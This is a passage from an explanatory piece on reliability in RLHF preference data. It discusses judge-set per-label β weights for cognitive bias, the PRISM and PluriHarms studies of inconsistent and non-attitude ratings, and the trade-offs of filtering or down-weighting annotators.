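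The trust values are also only relative measures of consistency, because the method rescales them so that the most trusted annotator has a value of 1 or −1. If every annotator became half as consistent, the values would stay about the same.

### A language model that sets β

An annotator's reliability may also vary from one answer to the next, because some questions invite a particular mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore give every label its own β. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the stated preference reflects a cognitive bias, and then

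β = logistic(k·(θ − D)) = 1 / [1 + exp(−k·(θ − D))]

Here θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of the two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A label with a D of 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula is almost a hard threshold.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to elicit biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases and covers many more biases. The researchers reduced each question to a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated biased feedback, without human annotators, by creating three labels that preferred the biased answer for every label that preferred the sound one. They trained reward models on these labels, used them to train a language model, and counted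 how often it gave the sound answer to new questions.

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Fixed or random β | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the original model on BRU was not statistically significant, because the test set had only 21 questions.

The fixed values of β, which ranged from 0.1 to 1, all failed to about the same extent, because changing β for every label changes the size of the reward gap but not which answer gets the higher reward. With three biased labels to one sound label, the best fit puts the biased answer ahead by log 3 divided by β, which is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1.

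Changing β for only some labels can reverse which answer gets the higher fitted reward. If the three biased labels have a β of 0.05 and the sound one has a β of 0.95, the best-fitting reward is about 2.5 higher for the sound answer.

A β that depends only on the question can't do this, because it gives all four labels the same value. Horter and colleagues tested a version of this question-only β on BRU, and the share of sound answers was 9.4%, compared with 54.6% when β depended only on the chosen answer.

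Lowering β weakens the effect of a biased label but does not correct it. If g is the sound answer's reward minus the biased answer's, the model assigns a probability of 1/[1 + exp(β·g)] to a label that prefers the biased answer. For any positive β, this probability rises as g falls, so the label always pulls the learned rewards towards favouring the biased answer. The pull is β/2 when the two rewards are equal and disappears at β = 0. Only a negative β would reverse it, and the logistic formula never gives a negative β. The sound answer can therefore receive the higher reward only if some labels favour it. If every annotator made the same mistake on a question, the method would at best learn almost nothing from their labels.

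In this experiment, the judge supplied most of the useful information. When Horter and colleagues used equal numbers of biased and sound labels, the labels cancelled out, and training gave 47.9% sound answers with a fixed β and 82.7% with the judge's βs. The judge alone identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs, after the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find and reverse its systematic errors.

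The results for individual biases support this explanation. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point.

This β is a weight on a label and doesn't measure the annotator. The judge is shown one answer without the same person's other answers. An annotator who commits the gambler's fallacy every time has perfect repeat agreement, but her labels will get a β near 0 if the judge spots the error. If she tosses a coin instead and happens to land on the sound answer, that label will get a β near 1. Horter and colleagues describe the weight as expected fidelity, and it is closer to fidelity than to any kind of consistency.

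It can track fidelity only to the extent that the judge knows what people would want without the bias. A question that tests for the gambler's fallacy has a right answer, but a question about how blunt a chatbot should be may not, and a judge that gives less weight to some answers to it is imposing its own view. The researchers acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret people's answers only where psychologists have long documented errors.

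### The same question asked twice

Repeated questions provide more direct evidence about annotators, but few preference datasets contain them. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in two datasets that use ratings instead of comparisons. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

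The researchers argue that some ratings don't express a preference at all. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave practically random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

PRISM reports 136 pairs of similar items that the same person rated at least 15 points apart. These were 20% of the pairs checked, but that figure doesn't show how often people rate the same reply inconsistently, because the two replies were the same in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, the person may have had a good reason to rate the replies differently.

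They then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a reader could see that reply as balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

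The classification depends on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly have a preference about. Neither the ratings alone nor β can separate these explanations. In the Boltzmann model, people choose at random if the reward gap is 0, as it is for someone who doesn't care how a chatbot says hello, or if β is 0, as it is for someone who isn't paying attention.

### The same request in different words

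PluriHarms included pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning, which let the researchers test frame invariance. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

The average rating of the reactor request fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, so the wording seems to have shifted people's ratings in a common direction. For a pair about finding security flaws in an app, the averages were 48 and 49, even though 22% of people rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart. Those differences could come from the wording affecting people in opposite ways, or from ordinary noise. PluriHarms didn't ask anyone to rate the same wording twice, so there is no baseline for telling these explanations apart.

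For the other four pairs, the researchers decided which request was more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, people rated that request as less harmful than the other by more than 15 points. The researchers treat this as a sign of non-attitudes, but concede that some people may have had unusual values.

### Inconsistency with a direction

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms annotator. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of their ratings. A low ratio means the annotator gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme.

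The half of annotators with the lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random noise around shared views, the two halves should have had about the same average.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose one annotator rates everything about weapons 90 and everything about privacy 10, while another judges each request separately and gives two 90s and three 10s on each theme. The first has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1.1, which the researchers would read as no better than random, even if she would give the same ratings next month. The more permissive annotators may therefore be less stable, or they may distinguish more carefully between harmless and dangerous requests on the same topic.

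Removing the annotators with high ratios changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. An appendix describes a simulation with random panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Dropping half the annotators at random might also change some verdicts, so a random half would be a useful control.

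According to the abstract, filtering moves average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the difference between the two halves' averages. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

### Whether to filter inconsistent annotators

If some annotators click at random, removing them makes the remaining data more informative. But annotators who are torn between two outputs can produce the same record as those who aren't paying attention.

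Suppose 60 annotators pick answer A over answer B 95% of the time, and another 40 pick each answer half the time. Together they pick A 77% of the time, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.2 between the answers. If a developer filters out the 40, the gap rises to 2.9. The larger gap is an improvement if the 40 were careless, but if they saw good arguments on both sides, it makes a contested question look nearly settled.

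Questions with an obvious answer can help to tell careless annotators from ambivalent ones, much like a calibration reward. Someone who answers even these inconsistently is probably careless, while someone who is inconsistent only on hard questions is probably ambivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and gave consistent answers on clear-cut items, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Asking annotators to justify their answers would help less, since in the choice blindness experiment, annotators also justified answers they never gave.

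Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat, so that each annotator sees at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, this adds only about $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats are too few to judge individuals precisely. If an annotator's true repeat agreement is 75%, their observed agreement will often be anywhere from 55% to 95%. A strict cut-off would therefore exclude many people by chance, which is a reason to give their answers less weight rather than discard them.

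The danger to minority views depends on how the developer defines reliability. Tests of whether people agree with others, like the trust values above, treat those who consistently hold a minority view as unreliable, while tests of whether people agree with themselves do not. In PluriHarms, demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, so filtering by it would probably not remove mainly one demographic group. It would still remove a disproportionate number of permissive annotators, so this seemingly routine data cleaning could make a chatbot stricter.

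Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting makes reward models better. They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes but using real disagreements for training, with methods that represent more than one view. This is sensible, but developers must be able to tell the two apart, which the researchers did by reading individual cases.

Consistency checks also miss annotators who reliably answer a different question from the one the developer intended. When asked which reply is more helpful, one person may always choose the more informative reply and another the more comforting one. Both can have perfect repeat agreement and a high β, so filtering for consistency would keep both. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups interpret the same item differently. Developers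 can also reduce the problem by asking separate questions about accuracy, completeness and tone instead of a single question about helpfulness.
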